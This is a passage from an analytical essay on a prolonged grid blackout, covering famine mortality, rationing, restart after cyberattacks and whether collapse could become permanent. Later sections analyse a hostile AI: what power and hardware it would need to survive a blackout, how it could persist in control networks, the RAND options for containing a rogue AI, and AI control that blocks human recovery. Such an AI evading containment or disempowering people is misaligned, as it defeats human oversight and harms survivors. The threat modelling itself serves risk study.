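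That reasoning appears to be the only analysis behind the claim. No published calculation seems to support either of Woolsey's figures, and he gave no separate source for the two-thirds. The later testimony presented a chairman's spoken answer to a question about a novel as a finding of the commission.

Food supply did not limit the American population to roughly 30 million in 1860, when the country was exporting grain and still clearing new farmland. Its farmers now have better seed and far more cultivated land. Even the yields that Moersdorf and colleagues predict without industry would feed the country if farmers could plant and harvest as much land as they do now. Graham's argument has some merit, because most Americans can't feed themselves, but a shortage of labor, working animals and transport would be a better reason to expect mass starvation than the population of 1860.

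Pry's testimony instead assumes that regional food warehouses hold about a month's supply for the country and that this food would begin to spoil after 72 hours. It leaves out the much larger grain stores.

### When food and water fail

Deaths per person-day are a poor guide once people stop eating, because hunger kills few people at first and then many at about the same time. The ten Irish prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 survived for 46 to 73 days. In a city of one million people with water but no food, nearly everyone would be dead after 75 days, but applying the blackout rate would give only about 700 deaths.

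Lack of water kills much faster, within days if people have nothing to drink. Most people would find some water, so the greater danger is disease from dirty water. After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rican households went an average of 68 days without running water. Most people survived, but they had bottled water, deliveries and hospitals. The same infections would kill many more people in a hungry population without antibiotics.

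After the first two months or so, the number of deaths would therefore depend mainly on how many people were getting enough food. A crude estimate of the share of the population that stored crops could feed for a year is

F = g · S / 365

S is the number of days the stored crops would last if everyone ate from them, and g is the share of those crops that reaches people. Richards puts S at 617 days in September, the lowest point of the year. For 90% of people to starve (F = 0.1), g would have to be only about 6%. For two-thirds to starve, it would be about 20%. If g were 59%, there would be enough for everyone. The formula leaves out the next harvest, which in September would be weeks away.

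A year without power would not be enough on its own to kill 90% of people. About 94% of the stored crops would also have to rot or stay where they were, the new harvest would have to fail or go undelivered, almost no food could come from abroad, and no large region could get its power back in time to help the others. Each of these is conceivable in some places, but all of them would have to happen nearly everywhere for a year, unless disease or violence killed people who had enough to eat.

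Two famines from the Second World War show how widely death rates can vary. In the winter of 1944–45, the western Netherlands lost most of its food deliveries, gas and electricity. Official rations fell below 1,000 kilocalories a day, and roughly 20,000 of about 4.5 million people died. Over six months, that is about 2.5 deaths per 100,000 person-days, not far above the Texas rate. In the siege of Leningrad, where food was far scarcer and the winter was brutal, perhaps 800,000 of about 2.5 million people died, though estimates vary widely.

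If the United States lost the same share of its people as Leningrad did in one of the worst sieges in history, about 100 million would die. A death rate of 90% would be nearly three times Leningrad's, across a whole country with large grain stores. The comparison doesn't rule out 90%, but anyone proposing it as an estimate needs to explain why the grain would not be delivered. A toll in the low millions seems more likely if most cities were receiving grain within two months, though it could reach tens of millions if many were not.

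### Rationing, migration and outside aid

Rationing would help most if it began early, while the food was still in warehouses and grain stores. Cutting the average diet from 2,100 kilocalories a day to 1,500 would make stocks last 40% longer and reduce the share of stored crops that had to reach people from 59% to 42%. People would lose weight, and some of the old and sick would die sooner, but the Dutch case suggests that a population can survive several months on less.

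Equal rations also matter because extra food does little for someone who already has enough to survive. If half the people in a town hoard twice their share, the other half get nothing, even though the town has enough for everyone. Rationing depends on people believing that the next delivery will come, which would be hard to keep believing during a blackout of several months.

Most of the stored crops are in farming regions, so moving a family there once would take less transport than carrying a year's food to them on the coast. But the people most at risk are the least likely to go. In Puerto Rico, the median age of those who left their households and did not return was 25, compared with 50 among those who stayed or died. Large numbers of migrants could also overwhelm the water supply in small towns and spread disease.

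Many of the Puerto Ricans who left went to the mainland, which still had power and supplies. In a national blackout, migrants would need a region that had restored its power. Even a few such regions could save many lives, because they could take in hospital patients and people who rely on medical equipment, who account for much of the death toll in ordinary blackouts.

Aid from abroad could replace a lot of stored food. Feeding every American for a day would take 222,000 tonnes of corn, which would fill about four ordinary grain ships. A year's supply would be around a sixth of the grain that countries normally trade in a year. But American exports would have stopped, so other importers would be competing for the remaining grain, and the first ships might take weeks to arrive. Ships with their own cranes could unload at ports without power, but trucks or trains would still have to carry the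 grain inland. If the collapse were global, the exporting countries would need their grain, fuel and ships at home.

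## How recovery would differ if AI were the cause

The death toll of a long blackout depends mostly on how soon power returns, which is affected by the cause of the collapse. A solar storm passes within days and leaves equipment either working or broken. If AI caused the collapse, most of the equipment might still work, but operators could not be sure which parts were safe to use, and whatever brought the grid down might still be active.

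The last column of the table covers everything from a faulty update to a hostile AI system, so its entries are broader than those in the other columns.

| | Solar storm | Nuclear pulse | Conventional cyberattack | AI-caused failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Some large transformers | Relays and control electronics, some transformers | Mostly small control and communications devices so far | None from a simple fault; possibly generators and transformers in an attack |
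| Geographic spread | Can reach several continents, worst where the ground conducts poorly | Everything within sight of the explosion | The companies that attackers have prepared for | Anywhere that runs the same software or has similar weaknesses |
| How long the cause lasts | Hours to days | Minutes | Until the attackers stop or lose access | Until engineers withdraw the faulty software or remove the hostile AI |
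| Trust in control systems | Mostly intact | Low until crews test each device | Low at the companies attacked | Low wherever the software runs, perhaps including the repair tools |
| Available help | Regions the storm spared | Regions beyond the horizon, unless there is a war | Neighboring utilities and equipment makers | Possibly little, if many countries need the same specialists |

### Restarting against an active attacker

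The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2015 also tried to stop the utilities from recovering. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers erased control computers and permanently disabled communications devices by overwriting their built-in software. They also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and tied up a call center so that customers could not report outages.

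Attackers can now do some of this much faster. Lee and Conway, two of the investigators, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that an operation that took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 took 45 seconds with the malware from the 2016 attack.

In DARPA's 2018 exercise on Plum Island, operators had spent six days bringing back two utilities when an attack knocked one of them out, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018). They still got power to the critical building by the end of the seventh day. That timing is weak evidence of how long a real restart would take, because the mock attackers adjusted the difficulty so that the operators would only just succeed.

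Incomplete cleaning is another danger. In the exercises, the attack hit restored parts again almost at once if crews connected them to infected ones, according to T&D World. The chance that a control network is completely clean is

P = cⁿ

where c is the chance that crews remove all the malware from one substation and n is the number of substations on the network. If c is 99%, a network of 200 substations has only a 13% chance of being clean, while a network of 10 has a 90% chance. Crews who divided the 200 substations into 20 separate networks could therefore expect about 18 of them to be clean. These figures are invented, and real mistakes would not be independent, since a tool that misses hidden code at one site will probably miss it at others. But they suggest keeping control networks apart even after operators have joined the power lines.

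A blackout also hinders a remote attacker, because phone masts and internet equipment lose power. But malware already inside a substation would need no outside connection, and each link engineers restored could give the attacker a way back in.

### Rebuilding software that nobody trusts

Power can return long before automation does. In Ukraine, customers had electricity again within six hours, but Claims Journal (2016) reports that the affected sites were still running under restrictions more than two months later. Lee and Conway say the utilities went without automation for almost a year.

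To trust a control computer again, engineers have to erase it, reinstall its software from a clean copy, reload the settings for that site and test the result. Finding a clean copy may be hard. SANS and E-ISAC think the attackers could have been inside the Ukrainian networks for six months or more, so any backup from that period might have contained their malware. An older backup would be safer but could have outdated settings.

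Engineers also need to know what went wrong. Lee and Conway point out that a malicious command may leave no trace in the equipment that carries it out. A utility that wasn't already recording its network traffic may never find the cause, and some organizations can't tell whether an incident was a cyberattack at all. False suspicions can also waste time. On Plum Island, researchers spent a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary oddity in the grid.

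If AI software was running the equipment, engineers could rule out tampering with the model's file by checking that it matches the developer's original. But if the original model caused the failure, reinstalling it would bring the fault back, and possibly nobody would know what to correct. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, lists longer recovery among the effects of AI whose decisions are hard to explain. Operators would probably have to run the grid without that software for some time.

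### Running the grid by hand

Ukraine restored power quickly because utility staff could work without the software. At one of the three utilities, attackers disconnected 30 substations serving 80,000 customers, starting at about 3:30 p.m. Staff went to the substations, switched them to manual control and closed the circuit breakers. Every customer had power again by 6:56 p.m., according to SANS, a security training organization. Landis+Gyr, an electricity meter manufacturer, reports that the crews on Plum Island also ended up switching by hand because they could not trust their computers.

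SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. One reason is the number of people needed. On 40-hour weeks, keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes at least four people, so staffing 5,000 substations would take more than 20,000. Solar farms and batteries are also harder to run by hand than a hydroelectric dam, because software controls how they feed power into the grid.

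Staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the skills they need. CISA and its partners warn of this but don't measure it, so the best evidence comes from other professions. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practiced flying by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments.

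In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes during those months may explain part of the drop.

If grid operators are like the pilots, they will remember how to close a breaker but may struggle to judge which one is safe to close. That judgment matters more in a restart and is harder to practice on a working grid. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA now advises operators to prepare to run in isolation for weeks to months and to practice working manually. CISA also advises them to assume that phones, internet and suppliers are unreliable and that attackers may already have some access. In July, CISA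 and its partners added joint advice on isolating vital systems (CISA, 2026).

Some software stops working when isolated because it can't contact its vendor to confirm a license. A utility would need to discover this in a drill and fix it before a collapse.

### Several continents at once, and who would help

Utilities have moved toward common equipment and software, according to Lee and Conway, so attackers have less need to tailor their work to each site. If AI agents can do the remaining tailoring with little effort, the differences between sites will protect utilities even less.

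A shared fault could reach many countries on the same day, as in the CrowdStrike failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, raise the same concern about shared AI models. But scattered failures across many countries seem more likely than a collapse everywhere, because power grids are less uniform than office computers and many plants use old controllers that a shared update would never reach.

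Even scattered failures would strain the supply of experts. On Plum Island, researchers often had to come out to adjust their own tools, and they waited an hour or two for the ferry. Defense One reports that in a real collapse the wait could be days or more, because too few specialists would be traveling from place to place. A failure of shared software would create competition for people who can rebuild control systems, rather than for transformers, as a solar storm does.

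Help would also depend on whom governments blamed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organization RAND in which analysts and current and former officials responded to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players who suspected China of the attack wanted to prepare for conflict with it. But players thought that if the attacker was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. It would be very hard to prepare for conflict with China while also seeking its cooperation.

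The players also doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous systems, and they wanted secure backup communications. The exercises are evidence of what experienced people find difficult, not of how a real crisis would turn out. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber writes that CISA is supposed to coordinate the American response but has no clear power to direct other agencies. Faulhaber recommends a physical operations center, because an attack on several sectors would probably disrupt digital communications.

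### How far AI depends on the grid

Recovery could be easier after a software failure than after a storm or nuclear pulse, because most of the heavy equipment may survive and people can disconnect a computer network. The equipment is less likely to survive if the failure is an attack. Lee and Conway note that attackers have already targeted protective relays and safety systems, which could let them create the conditions for physical damage.

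A hostile AI would also need data centers, electricity and repairs, and large data centers would struggle after a grid collapse. At the earlier rate of 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site running on diesel would burn about 650,000 liters a day, or some 22 tanker loads. A thousand 100-kilowatt generators, of the kind a hospital might use, would burn the same amount. If people controlled the fuel, they could stop delivering it.

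Some new AI data centers, however, have their own gas turbines and could operate as long as their pipelines supplied gas. An AI system may also need very little computing power to keep running. A server that can run many of today's open-weight models draws about 10 kilowatts, which could come from solar panels and batteries or from a small generator burning around 65 liters of diesel a day. If the blackout covered only one continent, copies elsewhere would lose only their connections to the affected area.

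Without repairs, the AI's hardware would fail too slowly to help recovery much. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory. Even if every interruption had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and more than 60% would still work after five years. Cooling systems and power supplies could fail sooner, but probably not within the few weeks that matter most for restoring power.

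A grid collapse would therefore reduce what a hostile AI could do in the affected region, perhaps by a lot, but would be unlikely to destroy the AI.

### AI as a repair tool

AI could also speed up a restart. For another DARPA program, a team built a sensor that picks up the faint radio signals a grid controller gives off. Machine learning compares those signals with the ones the controller's normal software produces. The sensor works from a distance and doesn't rely on the controller's own status reports, which malware can falsify. In its first exercise, the sensor was too fragile for field conditions and its warnings were not reliable enough. By the last exercise, in 2020, it was giving the restart teams useful alerts, although DARPA's account gives no error rate.

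More capable AI systems could probably compare thousands of device settings with clean copies, or suggest an order for reconnecting substations. But it would be dangerous for operators to depend on them, because a model in a distant data center is useless if the internet is down. If a widely used model caused the collapse, operators also could not trust repair tools built on it.

A restart is also a bad time to rely on a model's judgment. CISA and its partners warn that models become less accurate when new data differ from their training data, and few models will have been trained on much data from collapsed grids. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment. The safest arrangement is probably a tool that runs on an isolated laptop and proposes steps, which an operator checks with an independent voltage reading.

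### Shutting systems down on purpose

In the most extreme case, people might disable their own infrastructure to stop an AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers three options the United States could carry out quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer doesn't estimate their financial costs, but expects two of them to cause serious harm and doubts that any would work reliably.

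The most destructive option is to set off a series of nuclear explosions in space, each producing an electromagnetic pulse. One explosion produces at least three-quarters of the peak field strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so exposing the whole contiguous United States to a field that strong would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Data centers might still survive, since a metal-clad building without windows can cut the field to a tenth. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

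Vermeer counts damage to the grid mainly as collateral harm, though losing power could also hinder the AI. Damaging the grid deliberately would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI had backups or protected machines, people would have destroyed power and communications they needed without hindering the AI.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt banking, public safety and some industrial control systems. One method is to disable the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run these servers. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

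Governments could instead order the largest network companies to stop routing traffic, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, though the rest could still take other routes. All these methods would at best contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without the internet to coordinate the work.

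The third option is to release other software against the AI. Some programs would spread widely and use up the computing power the AI needed, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. Software that copies itself onto every computer it can reach could also get into the control systems of power plants, as NotPetya got into companies its makers may not have meant to hit.

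Vermeer left out cutting power to data centers because it is too local to stop an AI that has spread worldwide. But where people know which computers the AI is using, cutting their power looks much better than the other options. Operators could disconnect one data center, or even black out one region, and restore power later. They would also have to deal with any on-site generators.

### Three cases

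None of the three cases in the table has happened on a national scale. The times are inferences from smaller events, exercises and scenarios, and they assume a large grid in a rich country.

| Case | Most customers have power again | Worst-affected places | Normal automation returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 1–4 days | 1–2 weeks | Weeks to months |
| Human attack using AI | 3 days to 4 weeks | A year or more if large transformers are ruined | About a year |
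| Hostile AI still active | 2 weeks to several months, with rationing | No sound upper limit | After people remove or contain it |

A software fault might not cause a blackout. SANS investigators have seen many utilities lose their control software without any customer losing power, because a grid keeps running until something changes the position of its switches. To bring the grid down, the fault would have to send wrong commands or hide a growing problem from operators. If engineers identified the fault quickly, the restart could resemble those in Spain in 2025 or North America in 2003. It would take longer if nobody could find the cause, or if crews had to repair devices one at a time, as many companies did after the CrowdStrike failure.

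The six hours Ukraine took to restore power is too optimistic a guide to recovery from an attack by people using AI, because the attack there was small and the main grid kept running. The Lloyd's scenarios, in which 90% of customers have power again after two to four weeks, are a better guide to an attack that damages generators. AI could help attackers reach more sites and return more often. But people who attack a grid usually want something, and their government may fear retaliation, so they may stop once they have made their point. The longest delays would come from replacing ruined transformers, which takes just as long regardless of what destroyed them.

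If a hostile AI were still active, recovery would depend mainly on whether operators could shut it out of the grid's control systems. The most promising approach would be to disconnect the control networks from the outside, run small isolated sections of the grid by hand, and add substations only after crews had cleaned their computers. Places with hydroelectric dams and experienced staff might have some power within days. Restoring power to most customers would take much longer, because manual work is slow and small sections have little spare capacity. If the AI kept getting back in, recovery time would depend on how quickly people could find and remove it, which nobody has ever had to do across a whole country.

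## Whether a long blackout could become a permanent collapse

A blackout could last for years in some places and still end. It would become permanent only if people never managed to rebuild. Losing electricity would not by itself prevent them from rebuilding, because most of the tools, metal and knowledge needed to restore power would survive. The arguments for recovery depend on people being free to rebuild, so they are weakest if an AI brought down the grid and then stayed in control.

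### Three possible outcomes

In a long disaster, the people who ran the old systems get them working again, as they did in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria knocked out power for months.

When recovery from a collapse takes generations, the people who rebuild never knew what was lost. Rome, the first city to pass a million people, declined dramatically in the fifth century and did not regain its peak population until the 1930s, according to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill.

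In a permanent collapse, people survive but can never rebuild. Single regions have come close. *From Regions to the World* (Davies, 2024), a history of large crises, notes that the elaborate urban civilization of the Classic Maya never revived, although a simpler one developed farther north. The whole world has never collapsed, so nobody has seen whether it would recover.

Writers also disagree about what counts as a collapse. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez defines it as nearly all the world's critical systems, including power, water, industrial farming and government, producing little or nothing for more than six months. A Happier World defines it as losing the ability to make most industrial technology. A worldwide blackout of seven months could meet Rodriguez's definition even if everything then recovered. A year without power in the United States alone would not meet either definition.

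Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter test, calling a collapse irreversible only if people have permanently lost the conditions they need to restore enough of civilization's abilities. Recovery doesn't have to bring back today's institutions or technology. Failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove the collapse is permanent. Someone in Rome in the year 900 could have pointed to four centuries of decline and would still have been wrong to call it permanent. A claim of permanence therefore needs a reason why every realistic path to recovery would stay closed.

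Their analysis separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it proves permanent:

P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is a permanent loss, which could be extinction, irreversible collapse or losing all real influence over the future. C is the catastrophe, here a huge AI-caused blackout, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without C. Sienicki and Sienicki give no values. If C had a 5% chance and Q were 99%, the blackout would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk of permanent loss.

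Q, the chance of recovery if a blackout happens, can be misleading on its own. Suppose better preparation cut the chance of a blackout from 5% to 1%, but prevented only blackouts that people would have recovered from anyway. The risk of permanent loss would stay at 0.05%, so Q would fall from 99% to 95% even though the world had become safer.

Some writers consider permanent collapse almost as bad as extinction. *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that if such a collapse prevented something like 99.9% of future lives, people should worry about it for the same reason they worry about extinction. It also points out that several kinds of disaster seem much more likely to kill a large share of humanity than to kill everyone.

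### The case for recovery

Rodriguez studied whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, the last two with wrecked infrastructure and a colder climate, and thought extinction unlikely in all three. She thought it would become more likely than not only when the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. If the United States lost as large a share of its people as Leningrad did, the deaths would amount to only a little over 1% of the world's population.

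She is optimistic partly because between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. In her mildest case, she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and supplies to carry on without global industry. Others would have time to learn, because a much smaller population could live on leftover goods for between a year and a decade.

She acknowledges that untrained people often die in the wild. European explorers starved for lack of local knowledge in places where local people lived well. But she found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the facts that would have saved several of these expeditions. Survivors of a collapse would also have knives, lighters, plastic bottles and tarps.

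Survivors would also live in many separate places. If each group has a chance q of dying out, and the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all n groups die out is

P = qⁿ

If eight million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, though it is hard to see why a group that large would be so likely to die out. Both figures assume that the groups' fates are independent, and this assumption matters more than how the survivors are divided. Even a 1% chance of an event that killed every group would keep the overall risk at 1% or higher, however many groups there were.

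Rodriguez's argument is rough. She reports spending five to ten hours on whether people could survive without modern systems and one or two hours on conflict, and she calls her estimates of leftover supplies very rough. Her conclusion about extinction is still believable because its margin for error is so wide. Her argument is much less informative about whether the survivors could rebuild industry.

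MacAskill argues that even if 99% of people died, the 80 million left would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have modern machines, buildings and libraries. A Happier World concludes that they would probably industrialize again, although it could take centuries. Ladish (2020) expects full recovery from a collapse within a few decades to a couple of hundred years. He thinks recovery depends mostly on governments, because individuals lack the resources, and less on archives of knowledge.

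Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, doesn't expect even a severe pandemic to end civilization. He thinks enough people would survive to rebuild, according to a review of his book in Undark (2020). The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and the population took about two centuries to recover, but technology and the economy suffered little lasting harm.

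Hiroshima is another common example. The atomic bomb destroyed or damaged 90% of its buildings in 1945, yet within days some trains and water pumps were running again, and the population recovered within a decade. But the rest of Japan could help rebuild the city, so Hiroshima is better evidence about regional disasters than global ones.

A blackout would leave survivors better equipped than most of these disasters would, because it doesn't burn libraries or cool the climate. Places that use little electricity would lose less, and regions that kept their power could help others. Davies describes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's argument that when a complex society fails, less-affected neighbors usually step in, often by invading, and keep it from collapsing completely. This may be an unpleasant way to recover, but the society would not have collapsed permanently.

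### The case for doubt

Davies is more pessimistic about a global collapse. He thinks the modern world is less likely to collapse than older civilizations because it is richer and more inventive. If it did collapse globally, he expects that civilization would revive, but its advanced technology would probably be lost for good. No advanced region would be left to help, and earlier generations have already used up the richest ores and the fuels that were easiest to reach. What remains often takes advanced machines and a lot of energy to extract. Davies compares this to climbing a ladder and breaking each rung on the way up, so that someone who falls off can't climb it again.

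The argument is stronger for fuel than for metal. Most mined iron and copper is still in buildings, vehicles and wires, often in a purer form than any ore, but coal and oil can't be reused once burned. A Happier World also warns that easily accessible coal is disappearing, and that 80 million people would find it incredibly hard to industrialize without it. Charcoal can replace coal in ironmaking, and Brazil still uses it to make millions of tonnes of iron a year, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. Surviving hydroelectric dams would be a better starting point. Davies's argument also requires people everywhere to lose advanced technology, but even after a blackout of several years, many survivors would still know how to use it.

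Skills could disappear if the collapse lasted longer than a working life. A specialist who was 30 when the power failed could still train others 20 years later, but probably not 50. Books preserve facts better than they preserve the practical knowledge that comes from running a machine. Europeans largely lost the ability to make Roman concrete for more than a thousand years, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Starting recovery within a few years, even on a small scale, is therefore much safer than starting later with better plans.

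Conflict could destroy equipment and kill the people who know how to repair it. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after disasters, but as Rodriguez points out, those people could expect help to arrive. After a global collapse, she expects violent competition for food that would mostly stop once there was enough for those still alive. Her timing seems too hopeful, since groups can go on fighting over land or power when they have enough to eat. But the fighting might not continue everywhere, and recovery could begin wherever it stopped.

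Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a society could keep its equipment, experts and knowledge but be unable to organize them. That could easily happen in a long blackout without phones. It would severely delay recovery, but people could set up new governments and trade routes, as they have after past collapses.

Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, a book of studies of past societies. He summarized its conclusion in a comment on the A Happier World video, saying that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that neither can be ruled out. He considers it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. A long blackout could lead to such systems, because whoever decided which towns got food and power first would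 have great influence over everyone else and might keep it after the power returned.

### Steel, power and transformers

Some industries need one another's products before they can restart. A transformer factory needs steel, a steel mill needs power, and a power grid needs transformers. If all three stopped completely everywhere, none could restart before the others.

A grid needs its largest transformers only to send power over long distances. A mill near a working dam could therefore run on much smaller transformers, which are easier to find and move. Workers could also salvage the steel cores of burned-out transformers and wind new coils around them. If they couldn't get modern core steel, they could use the ordinary silicon steel that manufacturers relied on before the 1930s. Transformers made with it would work, though they would waste more energy.

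The loop also needs little energy compared with what it makes available. Suppose a large transformer takes 1,000 megawatt-hours to build, including its metal. A 50 MW hydroelectric plant could supply that in 20 hours. Once installed, a transformer that connected 200 MW of stranded generation would deliver that much energy in five hours.

A simple model shows how an industrial island could grow:

K(t) = K₀ · e^((g − d)·t)

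Suppose each unit of working industrial capacity builds 0.6 new units a year, while 10% of working capacity wears out. If 2% of the old capacity still worked at the start, it would grow back to 100% in about eight years, and starting from 1% would take only 17 months longer. Starting from zero, capacity would never recover, because nothing would be left to build more. These rates are invented, and real growth would slow as the easy repairs ran out, but the example suggests that having some working industry matters much more than exactly how much. However, if equipment wore out faster than people could replace it, even a large surviving share would shrink.

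A grid island also has to be big enough for its largest machines. A steel furnace that draws 60 MW can switch on and off suddenly. The usual restart limit on sudden changes in load is 5% of running capacity, so the furnace would need an island of 1,200 MW. The Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State has more than five times that capacity, but many places have no power source close to that size. They would have to use smaller furnaces or trade for steel.

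Longer loops are harder to break. If a factory depends on 50 suppliers and each has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all 50 work is about 8%. Computer chips are probably the worst case, because making them requires very pure chemicals and machines that only a few companies can build. But a grid can run without new chips, since engineers protected grids with mechanical relays for much of the twentieth century. People could therefore restore electricity decades before the rest of modern technology, and that could still be a recovery by Sienicki and Sienicki's standard.

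### If people were not free to rebuild

Every step in these arguments assumes that nobody stops the survivors. An AI that remained in control could forbid a town to restart its dam, seize the steel or cut off trade between islands. In the model of industrial growth, it could keep d above g. It could also threaten every group of survivors at once, so their fates would no longer be independent, and having many groups would offer much less protection. An AI in control would be worse than one that keeps attacking the grid, because people can repair equipment between attacks.

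Electricity might return without people recovering their freedom, because an AI that needed power would have a reason to restore the grid. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord distinguishes a world that has lost civilization from one with "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Sienicki and Sienicki similarly include permanent disempowerment, in which people might be numerous and prosperous but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future. This could develop gradually, without any blackout, as people handed more decisions to automated systems, but it wouldn't be permanent as long as people could still take those decisions back.

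Permanent control would be hard for an AI too, because it would depend on the same industrial loops. If 9% of its chips failed each year, the rate suggested earlier by Meta's training run, fewer than 1% would still work after 50 years. To replace them, it would need chip factories and everything that supplies them, which is the longest loop in industry. If it needed people to run those factories, they might be able to refuse, although it could threaten them or offer them food and power. If its robots could mine, build and repair without human help, people would lose that leverage, and surviving books, tools and dams would no longer be good reasons to expect a recovery.
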